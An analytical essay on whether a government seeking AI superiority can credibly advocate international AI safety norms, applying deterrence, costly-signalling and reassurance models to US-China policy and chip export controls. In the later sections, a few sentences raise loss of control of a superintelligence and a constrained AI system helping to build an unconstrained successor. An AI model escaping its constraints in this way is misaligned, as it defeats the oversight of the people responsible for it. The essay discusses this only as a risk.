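# Can a government seeking AI superiority credibly advocate international AI safety norms?

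## The question, the stated policies and the kinds of norm at issue

The United States and China each want to lead in artificial intelligence, and each at times asks other countries to accept rules about the technology's dangers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended both aims in a television interview on 20 November 2026. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports his view that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said that an agreement between Presidents Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in major military actions had nothing to do with that competition.

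When a government says it seeks both AI superiority and international safety norms, other governments have to decide whether to believe what it says about norms. A norm is a shared standard of conduct for states, whether or not they have written it into a binding treaty. A government's advocacy of a norm is credible when its audience believes it because an insincere government would be unlikely to say or do the same. A leading government that urges caution may fear the technology or may want its competitors to slow down, and the two motives look alike from outside. A government that is behind meets the same suspicion, since caution at the frontier would give it time to catch up. A superiority policy, meaning a declared aim of staying ahead of rivals in AI, makes the self-serving motive easy to suspect but does not prove it, because a government that wants to win may also want to avoid an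 accidental war.

### What the two governments have declared

The fullest statement of American policy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025. On its first page, President Donald Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In the introduction, three officials write that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits.

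Much of the plan concerns permits, electricity and deregulation at home. On foreign policy, the White House proposed to export the whole American "stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, and to deny advanced computing power to adversaries. It wanted allies to adopt matching export controls. If they instead sold adversaries what the United States withheld, it said the United States should use tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export law to certain foreign goods that depend on American technology. The White House also complained that the United Nations, the G7 group of rich democracies and other bodies had too often promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or had let Chinese companies shape their work. It told the State and Commerce Departments to argue within these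 bodies for approaches that favour innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence.

The plan also covers safety, mostly as a matter of national security. The White House directed a unit of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to evaluate the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and the development of biological or nuclear weapons. It reasoned that because America leads, the risks in American models probably preview what adversaries will soon possess. It also wanted suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders and verify customers, and called it essential to work with allies until other countries did the same. This amounts to a safety norm, though it isn't labelled as one, and it appears some twenty pages after the demand for dominance.

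Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the policy to the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that he totally rejected any attempt by such bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance" on AI. He was objecting to international bodies claiming authority over what states and companies do with the technology. He did grant, according to the UN's transcript of the meeting, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), that improper use of AI can erode deterrence, destabilise relations between states and reinforce political control. His remedy was "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", along with the independence of nations. He also dismissed "so-called existential risk", the possibility that AI could destroy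 humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, as an ideological fixation. This matters for credibility because an audience has little reason to believe a government that asks for protection against a danger it has dismissed.

"We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios (2026) said in New Delhi in February 2026, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, adding that governance must be local because it must serve the needs of particular people. He argued that policy focused on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries. Yet the international efforts he told his audience to avoid were those that are "purely symbolic" or that sacrifice national self-determination. He offered bilateral diplomacy, exports of American technology with finance for poorer buyers, and industry-led standards for AI agents (systems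 that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). He also said that rules to safeguard the public are necessary to earn trust in AI, provided that each country makes its own. The United States then endorsed the summit's Delhi Declaration alongside China and all the other G7 countries, as the think tank Brookings noted, although it had not joined the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier.

American conduct at the UN suggests a wider refusal than this wording requires. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve an independent scientific panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel's task is to assess the technology's effects, which is far from centralised control. Newsday reported that the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, nevertheless called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and, in the same statement, promised support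 for "like-minded nations working together".

The administration left room for cooperation that governments choose case by case. In 2025 the United States told the UN committee on disarmament that it was ready to engage with individual countries. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, named cyber threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes as candidates for joint work. He added that the administration had not yet settled how to proceed, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). By the autumn the administration was also talking to China, its main rival. On 9 September Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. A week later Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S.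 open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, reported that the United States would discuss common dangers with Beijing. The 2025 policy papers referred to like-minded partners, and China is plainly not one, so the talks fit the policy only as diplomacy between sovereign states, which it also allowed.

China also declares both aims. Its State Council's 2017 national plan set the goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. In the Security Council, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu spoke immediately before Kratsios and called for a central UN role in governing AI, continued human control of the technology, and restraint in its military use, particularly by major countries, according to the UN transcript. Ma also condemned "high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls, so the speech combined a call for safety with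 a demand that would help Chinese companies buy chips. China's AI plan of July 2025 promotes a widely recognised framework for safety governance and does not name the United States, according to a comparison of the two countries' plans in Just Security.

### How far ahead the United States is, and how far ahead it wants to be

Estimates from late 2026 put the American lead in AI models at a matter of months. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best downloadable model, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American, on 3 December. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap between downloadable models and the frontier. Neither estimate covers the stronger models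 that the leading American laboratories have not released, so the true gap may be larger.

The gap appears to be longer in chips. Bessent said in the November interview that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, though he has an interest in showing that American restrictions work. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again in the week of the two presidents' meeting, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

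"Superiority" can mean at least three things, and the answer depends heavily on which one a government seeks. One is a modest lead, enough to encounter new dangers first and to defend against a rival's systems. Bessent's argument about Chinese cyberattacks requires only this kind of lead, as does the Action Plan's reasoning about previewing risks.

A more ambitious aim is a lead so large that other countries accept the leader's rules because they need its technology or fear its power. The export programme and the plan's remark about who sets global standards both suggest this aim. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the July 2025 order on AI exports as a bid for worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models, with the purpose of maintaining American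 dominance.

The most extreme aim is a lasting monopoly, in which only one state has the most powerful systems and it stops anyone else from building them. No American text cited here states that goal, though the word "unchallenged" points toward it. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic account, summarised the Security Council speech as declaring that the United States would be the world's AI leader "in perpetuity", a phrase Kratsios did not use. Permanent leadership is still less than monopoly, but a worried rival may act before it knows which of the two the United States intends.

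American officials switch between these meanings without saying so. The plan compares AI to the space race, which the United States won by reaching the Moon first, although the Soviet Union kept its rockets and continued its space flights. The plan promises both a victory of that kind, which is compatible with many agreements, and lasting dominance, which is compatible with far fewer.

### Three kinds of norm

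The norms at issue differ as much as the ambitions do. A use norm governs what AI may do. One example is the November understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions.

A process norm governs how developers and governments build or handle AI. Examples include testing a model before release and warning others of an accident. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, before the November meeting, Bessent expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models and said they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other.

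A capability limit caps or slows the growth of AI's power, for example by setting a ceiling on the computing power that a developer may use to train one model. The two governments have agreed to no such limit. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes their dialogue as "without a commitment to slow AI development". Trump had accepted the incident channel in September, The Straits Times reported, but said that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

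### Deterrence and arms control

The concept of deterrence, from the study of nuclear weapons, helps in judging whether rivalry and rules can coexist. Deterrence means preventing an act by threatening a response that would make the act not worth doing. Suppose a state would gain G from an attack but expects, with probability p, retaliation that would cause it a loss L. The threat deters the state if p × L is greater than G. A defender can therefore strengthen the threat by making retaliation more harmful or more likely.

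The threat must also come with assurance, meaning that the other side must expect to be safe if it shows restraint. A state that expects to be attacked anyway gains nothing by holding back. Nuclear powers deter one another largely because each expects to have enough weapons left after a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. A technology that helped one side find or intercept those weapons would lower p. The weaker side might then build more weapons, or feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if the stronger side had only meant to protect itself. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. It gives a rival much more than lost trade to worry about when another state has an AI lead with military uses.

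Arms control consists of limits on weapons or their use that rivals agree to while their rivalry continues. They can do this without trusting each other or wanting the same future, as long as they share an interest in avoiding some outcome, such as an accidental war or a ruinously expensive build-up. They may cap the number of missiles, prohibit certain tests or set up an emergency line between capitals. Deterrence usually stays in place, and the agreement is meant to make it more stable. Many such agreements depend on verification, which is how each party checks that the others comply. The standing fear is breakout, in which one party cheats or withdraws to gain a decisive lead.

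If rivals can bargain in this way, a government's wish to win does not by itself show that its call for limits is insincere. Its credibility depends on how much it would give up under the proposed limit, which varies with the norm and the kind of superiority it seeks.

### Why the answer may differ for each pairing

A government that wants a modest lead in AI can easily reconcile that aim with proposing a use norm, such as human control of nuclear launches. It gives up little by keeping the rule, and it shares its rival's interest in avoiding a war that a machine starts by mistake. But because the rule requires so little sacrifice, an insincere government could propose it just as readily, which makes the proposal weaker evidence of sincerity.

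The size of a government's lead starts to matter with a process norm. A month of extra testing that its rival skips uses up a third of a three-month lead but very little of a three-year one. A larger lead can therefore make a promise to test more believable, at least to an audience that does not fear the lead itself. A government strong enough to dictate terms could go further and make testing a condition of supplying its technology. An ally might take that as proof that the government is serious, while a country outside the alliance might see only rules it had no part in writing.

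Capability limits are harder, and their effect depends on how the parties set them. A common ceiling lets the follower catch up, so a leader with a few months' advantage would lose it almost at once. A freeze at present levels preserves the gap, and the follower will suspect that this is its purpose. American controls on chip exports already work somewhat like a capability limit that one side imposes on the other, so Beijing has reason to see any further proposal as another one-sided limit.

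A state with a lasting AI monopoly would have trouble being believed even in the easy case, a promise never to misuse its systems. No one could punish it for breaking the promise, so others would have only its word to rely on. If it called for a worldwide limit on capabilities, it could show good faith only by accepting a limit as strict for itself as for everyone else, which would mean giving up its monopoly.

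## What makes a government's call for restraint believable

Suppose the United States proposes that every country test its most powerful AI models before releasing them. Officials in Beijing cannot observe the motive behind the proposal, but they can estimate how much more likely Washington would be to make it if it sincerely wanted the rule than if it only wanted to slow Chinese companies down. The greater the difference, the more credible the proposal is.

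Credibility in this sense concerns what an audience should infer, whereas sincerity is a fact about the speaker. A sincere government may be unable to prove its motives, and a deceitful one may fool others for years. Credibility also differs from consistency, the match between a government's words and its deeds. Breaking one's own rule is evidence against a speaker, but keeping a rule proves little if doing so requires no sacrifice. Credibility doesn't require moral standing, the right to criticise others, either. A smoker has little standing to lecture other smokers but may be quite believable about the effects of cigarettes.

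Audiences can also misjudge a government's actions, and disbelieve it even when it has done enough to be believed. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, call a cooperative act objectively credible if states with benign intentions are more likely to perform it than hostile states are. They define its subjective credibility as how much policymakers actually change their minds when they see it.

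### Why speeches carry little weight

A speech in favour of safe AI is usually cheap talk, meaning a statement that sincere and insincere speakers can make equally easily. Both would like others to hold back, so both have reason to give the speech. An audience that understands this should not change its opinion in response.

Some political scientists think that a statement can carry information even when making it requires no sacrifice. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that a threat is informative because it may change how others see the state's intentions, and a state accepts that risk only if it is sufficiently resolved. This argument is harder to apply to a call for restraint, which normally improves the speaker's image, though it can also make the speaker look weak. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that officials who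 seem too eager for arms control may convince the other side that it can extract concessions elsewhere. An appeal for talks is therefore slightly informative if a sincere government is more willing to take this risk than an insincere one.

*Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) goes further, using a formal model to show that states can reassure each other just by keeping up a cooperative outward narrative. As the title suggests, this may work because a hostile state has to hide its aims, and hiding them has drawbacks. The United States has largely given up this kind of reassurance by publicly announcing that it wants unchallenged dominance. Its openness may help it in one respect, because a government that admits it is competing has less to hide. A rival may find a narrow promise from such a government, such as keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons, easier to believe than a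 general profession of goodwill.

### Four ways to make a promise costly

A costly signal is an act whose consequences would deter an insincere government from imitating it. The political scientist James Fearon described two kinds in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A leader who ties hands takes a step that will do the leader harm later, but only if the leader fails to follow through. The usual example is a public pledge that voters would punish the leader for breaking. A leader who sinks costs uses up resources at the outset, for instance by mobilising troops, and cannot recover them. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

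Fearon drew this distinction for threats, but it also applies to promises of restraint. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) observed that it rests on whether the state bears a signal's cost now or later and whether that cost depends on the state's later actions. The answers can combine in four ways, so Quek added instalment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's pair. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023).

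| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | At the outset | None | Building testbeds, or requiring licences for AI algorithms |
| Instalment | Later, once or over time | None | Continued verification of AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
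| Reducible | At the outset | It can recover some of the cost by keeping its word | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

These examples are weaker signals than they appear. A government bent on dominance would also build testbeds, because it wants its own weapons to work, and would want to know where AI chips are so that it can enforce export controls. An act signals sincerity to the extent that an insincere government would sacrifice more by doing it than a sincere one would, and even an expensive program can demand the same sacrifice from both. Licensing is a stronger signal because it burdens the companies whose speed provides the lead.

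The size of a signal's cost also matters. In Quek's experiments, tied hands, sunk costs and instalment costs raised credibility sharply when they were high but did not raise it when they were low. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. If governments react as Quek's participants did, a token gesture on AI safety will usually be no more credible than a speech.

Governments also dislike binding themselves. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* that states preferred flexible commitments during the Cold War because they feared being dragged into the wrong war, disputing the common view that they tied their hands throughout it. Leaders have a similar reason to stay flexible on AI, since they cannot know what the next generation of models will be able to do. Even a well-meaning government would therefore often refuse a binding rule, so an American refusal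 is weak evidence of bad faith, though it still leaves others with less to rely on.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

A government that leads in AI can also try to secure a norm by pressure, for example by withholding chips from countries that refuse to test their models. Pressure has its own credibility problem, which the economist Thomas Schelling identified in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He wrote that the threat "One more step and I shoot" can deter only if it carries the unspoken assurance, "And if you stop I won't."

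Schelling thought this assurance was harder to give when trying to make someone act, which he called compellence, than when trying to deter them. A state that deters can demonstrate its assurance every day by not attacking, while a state that demands a retreat of one mile has to persuade the other side that it won't then demand a second. The chip example is a case of compellence, in which Chinese officials would have to believe both that they would lose chips if they refused and that they would get relief if they complied. The Commerce Department extended its chip restrictions the week the two presidents met in November, which gave those officials a reason to doubt that relief would come.

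Greater strength makes a government's assurances of restraint harder to believe. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) presented a nationally representative sample of Americans with a hypothetical dispute in which China made demands of the United States. They varied China's power and its record of restraint. When China was more powerful, respondents found its threats more credible and its assurances less credible. A reputation for restraint made its assurances more credible.

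This may help explain why strong states prevail only about a third of the time when they try to coerce others, according to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, an introduction to a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly. The book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps that make a threat credible and severe also undermine the promise to withhold punishment. A bigger American lead would thus make it harder for other countries to ignore a demand for safety rules, but also give them less reason to believe a promise to ask for nothing more.

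### How rivals build trust, with a worked example

A state can offer assurance without making a threat. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) asked how two states that both prefer to cooperate could each learn that the other does too. His central result is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

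A small example shows how this works. Two governments each choose between restraint and racing. A trustworthy government values the outcomes as follows:

- 3 if both show restraint
- 2 if it races while its rival holds back
- 1 if both race
- 0 if it holds back while its rival races

An exploitative government reverses the top two values. It gets 3 from racing against a restrained rival and 2 from mutual restraint, so it always does better by racing.

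Take a trustworthy government that puts the probability of its rival being trustworthy too at p. Assume that a trustworthy rival would show restraint and an exploitative one would race. The expected values are:

Restraint: 3 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 3p

Racing: 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Restraint is the better choice when 3p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is greater than 0.5. If the government starts at p = 0.4, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing is worth 1.4, so it races. Two governments that would both have preferred restraint can end up racing only because p starts too low.

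Now suppose the rival gives a speech in favour of AI safety. Both types of government would give it, with probability 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, yields:

(0.4 × 1) ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.4

The speech changes nothing. Suppose instead that the rival does something costly, such as opening its testing records to foreign experts, which a trustworthy government would always do and an exploitative one would do only 20% of the time:

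(0.4 × 1) ÷ (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.4 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.77

Restraint is now worth about 2.3 and racing about 1.8, so the government holds back. If p starts at 0.4, any act that an exploitative government would fake less than two-thirds of the time is enough to pass the threshold. If distrust is deeper and p starts at 0.1, the act in this example raises it only to about 0.36, and the race continues.

Kydd's full model has two rounds, and the stakes of the first can vary. If they are very low, an exploitative government will cooperate too, then cheat in the second round, when it has more to gain. If they are very high, even a trustworthy government will not risk cooperating. Kydd showed that there is always a range between these extremes in which only trustworthy governments cooperate, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". By this reasoning, the American and Chinese channel for reporting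 AI incidents is a sensible first step but a poor test of trustworthiness, because a government that intended to cheat on larger matters would lose little by taking part.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played the game for money with payoffs in the same proportions as those above. They told players that the chance of facing a trustworthy partner was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The mechanism worked, in that trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves when the opening stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. But initial distrust reduced cooperation far more than Kydd had predicted. When the chance was one-third, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the decisive round 60 to 80% of the time, even at middling stakes. Although students playing for a dollar may not behave like heads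 of government, the experiment tested the theory under close to ideal conditions, and real rivals have much more to fear.

### What the example leaves out

In the example, being exploited is only slightly worse than a mutual race. If falling behind could threaten a government's security, it might value that outcome at −5 instead of 0. It would then hold back only if p exceeded about 0.86, so the costly act that raised p to 0.77 would no longer be enough. If being exploited were worth 0.5, barely worse than racing, p would need to be only about one-third, and the government could hold back without any signal. This is one reason the same two rivals might agree on a use norm, where cheating gains little, but not on a capability limit.

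The example also treats trust as one-sided, but each government must trust the other and expect the other to trust it. The example sorts governments into two types, although a real government might honour a ban on AI-controlled nuclear launches and cheat on a limit on computing power. The 20% figure is invented, and no intelligence agency could estimate the real figure with much confidence. Finally, the example assumes the rival sees the act clearly, which depends on monitoring.

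In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) gives three reasons why showing good intentions is generally harder than showing resolve. First, a state whose power is growing may cooperate only because others can still constrain it, so its present behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do later. Second, reassuring others often leaves even an honest state more vulnerable, which discourages it from trying. Third, observers may not know which issue a signal concerns. If Washington relaxed a restriction on chips, Beijing could not easily tell whether the aim was stability or more sales for American companies.

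Restraint may also be possible without either government coming to trust the other more. In the commentary *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, accepts that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained. She proposes that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown or pause, and that cheating be likely enough to be detected, and penalized heavily enough, that complying is the better choice. In the example, a penalty that cut an exploitative government's gain from cheating from 3 to 1.5 would leave it better off with mutual restraint, which is worth 2. Even if it were no more trustworthy than before, it would keep the agreement as long as it expected its rival to do the same.

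### Promising restraint from a position of overwhelming strength

Penalties work only while somebody can impose them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what happens if AI gives the United States a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way against every other state indefinitely. They doubt that this is certain or even possible, but they worry that a rival who feared it might attack first. They therefore ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use such power to threaten their survival.

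Patell and Guest identify two problems. The "power shift" problem is that a loss large enough to restrain the United States today may be trivial once AI has made it vastly richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change, because new leaders take office or because new capabilities tempt the current ones. Patell and Guest express this as a limit on the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive. A rival refrains from fighting only if that chance is no greater than what it would lose by fighting now divided by what it would lose if exploited later. If the rival would lose 20 units by fighting and 100 by being exploited, it would tolerate a risk of at most 20%.

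In the model, sunk and instalment costs cannot make a promise of restraint believable. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, so it will accept any such cost that a restrained government would. Tied hands and reducible costs can work, but only if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least as large as the gain from domination. Even an aggressive government would then make the promise and keep it, so the rival would be safe despite learning nothing about American motives. Ordinary reputational penalties are probably too small, since American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may no longer be able to.

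Patell and Guest propose adopting many partial measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, audit any removal of safeguards from its own models, and give Congress a stronger say before a first strike. They also suggest telling more members of Congress about the most secret weapons programmes.

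More speculative proposals would impose direct physical or financial limits. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, using them remotely and forfeiting them if it attacked. It could build "active shields", weapons that fire only in response to aggression. It could also install mechanisms that automatically lock or destroy key American assets if they detect an American first strike.

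Patell and Guest acknowledge severe difficulties. An aggressive United States might seize its chips back. An adversary might trick a shield into staying locked, or set off the automatic punishment with a false alarm. Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse forbidden requests, and a rival would also need to know that no secret system existed. A constrained system might help build an unconstrained successor. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today.

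They are more hopeful about the uncertain conditions governments actually face. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one for conquest. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war, and might need to last only until the rival caught up.

Refraining from conquest is a narrower commitment than supporting AI safety norms, since a government could keep its promise never to destroy a rival and still skip every safety test. Still, the power shift problem applies to safety norms too. Ordinary penalties can hold a country to its word when it is a few months ahead, but they weaken as its lead grows.

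### Three audiences for the same act

A government's rival, its allies, third states, and its own companies and agencies all watch what it does, and they want different things. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* distinguishes the conditional promise to a rival, "if you comply, I will not harm you", from the promise to an ally, "I will defend you". If Washington lifted some chip controls in return for Chinese safety testing, Beijing might see this as evidence of good faith. An ally that had given up sales to match those controls might conclude that Washington bargains away its partners' sacrifices. Third states outside any alliance also worry that a safety rule could leave them dependent on whoever writes the tests.

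Companies and agencies look for signs that they will have to comply. A pledge to test models means little to a developer if no official has the authority to delay a release. How companies respond also affects whether foreign governments believe the pledge. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the *British Journal of Political Science*, uses a model to show that a leader's bare statement of intent can become credible when firms under strong competitive pressure make expensive changes because they expect cooperation. If American laboratories hired testers and postponed releases because they expected an agreement to hold, Chinese officials would have better evidence than a speech could provide. Companies' conduct can also weaken a government's credibility, since foreign governments may treat it as the state's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that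 Chinese military analysts viewed the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American power.

The same act can reassure one audience and alarm another even when the government means what it says. CSET gives the example of American statements about "democratic AI", which tie the technology to human rights and privacy. These statements signal American values to other democracies, but they risk a breach with partners who do not share those values and invite charges of hypocrisy. Patell and Guest find a similar danger in two of their own proposals. If the Pentagon tightened its directive on autonomous weapons, or announced stricter oversight of secret AI programmes, it might reassure members of Congress, but a rival might conclude that the United States had new weapons worth regulating and speed up its own work.

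Speaking privately to the rival avoids some of these misunderstandings, but a government risks less by breaking a secret promise because nobody else knows about it. A public promise puts more at stake and gives domestic opponents something to attack. Weisiger finds it hard to imagine an American president reaching an arms control agreement without a significant faction in Congress opposing it. That opposition can make the president's commitment more convincing to a rival, who can see the political risk the president is taking, but it also gives the rival reason to wonder whether the next president will keep the agreement.

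## The case that seeking superiority undermines the call for safety norms

A government can send costly signals of restraint and still fail to persuade its rival, because its pursuit of a lead is evidence of the opposite intention. The argument that superiority and safety norms conflict in this way has four premises:

1. A state that seeks AI superiority makes its rivals less secure.
2. A leader gains most from rules that freeze its lead, so rivals read its proposals as containment, an attempt to hold them back.
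3. Racing raises the cost to the leader of obeying the rules it proposes.
4. A rival that sees all this will not restrain itself.

If all four are true, the leader's policy defeats its own call for safety norms, even if the call is sincere.

### When a lead makes a rival less secure

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the classic account of the subject, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attacking is easier than defending. Where defence is easier, a state can protect itself without acquiring the means to conquer its neighbour, and falling slightly behind is not fatal. The severity also depends on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If they can, a state that only wants to be safe can build fortifications and its neighbours will understand why. The dilemma is mild when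 defence is easier than offence and can be told apart from it, and at its worst when neither is true.

Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them or help intruders exploit them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and both may enter a war expecting to win. It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. Some analysts fear that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would undermine nuclear deterrence. Others, including James Fearon, think countermeasures would defeat such efforts.

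The "triple risk" of the title is that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or help create a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that nobody controls. The danger of losing control has no close parallel in older arms races, and it gives a rival reason to fear the leader's carelessness as well as its strength.

The best objection to the first premise is that a short lead may threaten nobody. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make this point in *Against racing to AGI*, although they oppose racing. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental task. They dispute the assumption, made by advocates of racing, that whoever builds AGI first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, because progress may come in many small steps. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level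 15 but not one just behind it.

They also doubt that a country could build a large lead, because its rivals could steal its models, train their own on its outputs, or sabotage its data centres. They put AI companies' computer security at about two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means withstanding attacks by the most capable states.

This objection is persuasive for a government that wants to stay a few months ahead. It is less persuasive for one that has announced a goal of unchallenged dominance, since its rival has to plan for the possibility that the policy succeeds. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They also give reasons for calm, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over research that looks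 harmless. The premise therefore holds mainly for a large or lasting lead with military uses. A modest lead is alarming mostly when the rival cannot tell whether the leading government will be content with it.

### Chip controls and the containment reading

American controls on chip exports are the biggest obstacle to convincing Beijing that Washington's safety concerns are sincere. The Commerce Department announced its latest restrictions on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. They targeted chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, including in Thailand and Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

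The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely smuggling routes. It took effect on 19 November, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The two presidents were due to meet that day.

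There is a serious case for reading the rule as a safety measure. The Bureau warns that models trained on these chips could help develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because they do not pose the same threat, which is consistent with trying to block dangerous uses while leaving ordinary business alone. The rule also covers countries other than China, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

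The same text also supports reading the rule as an instrument of dominance. The Bureau says that its restrictions will "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips, whatever those models are for. Whether a company needs a licence depends on where it has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses. A Chinese laboratory that tested its models more carefully than any American competitor would still be subject to the restriction. American companies with data centres in the five listed countries can receive chips without the new licence if they meet reporting requirements. The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), pairs the protection of national security with a commitment to promote American technology around the world.

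Beijing publicly takes the second view. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, according to Global Times's *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry had made a similar complaint in June about an earlier American move to close loopholes, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026).

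These statements have limited value as evidence, because China wants the chips and would probably object whatever its officials privately believed about American motives. They also concern trade restrictions, so they do not establish that Beijing would see a proposal for safety testing the same way. They do show that Beijing already describes American policy as containment and could say the same of such a proposal.

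Under the credibility test used earlier, the rule gives Beijing little evidence of motive, because a government worried about weapons and a government seeking dominance would both want it. Its timing doesn't make the motive clear either. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned days before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that the Justice Department is investigating over the possible diversion of chips to China. (Megaspeed says it complies with export law.) The scandal put domestic pressure on the administration to act. Trump had also threatened or imposed technology restrictions before earlier high-level meetings, AsiaOne noted, so the rule may have been a bargaining tactic. He said his own officials were divided, with one who "wants to be friendly with China" and another who wants "a blowup".

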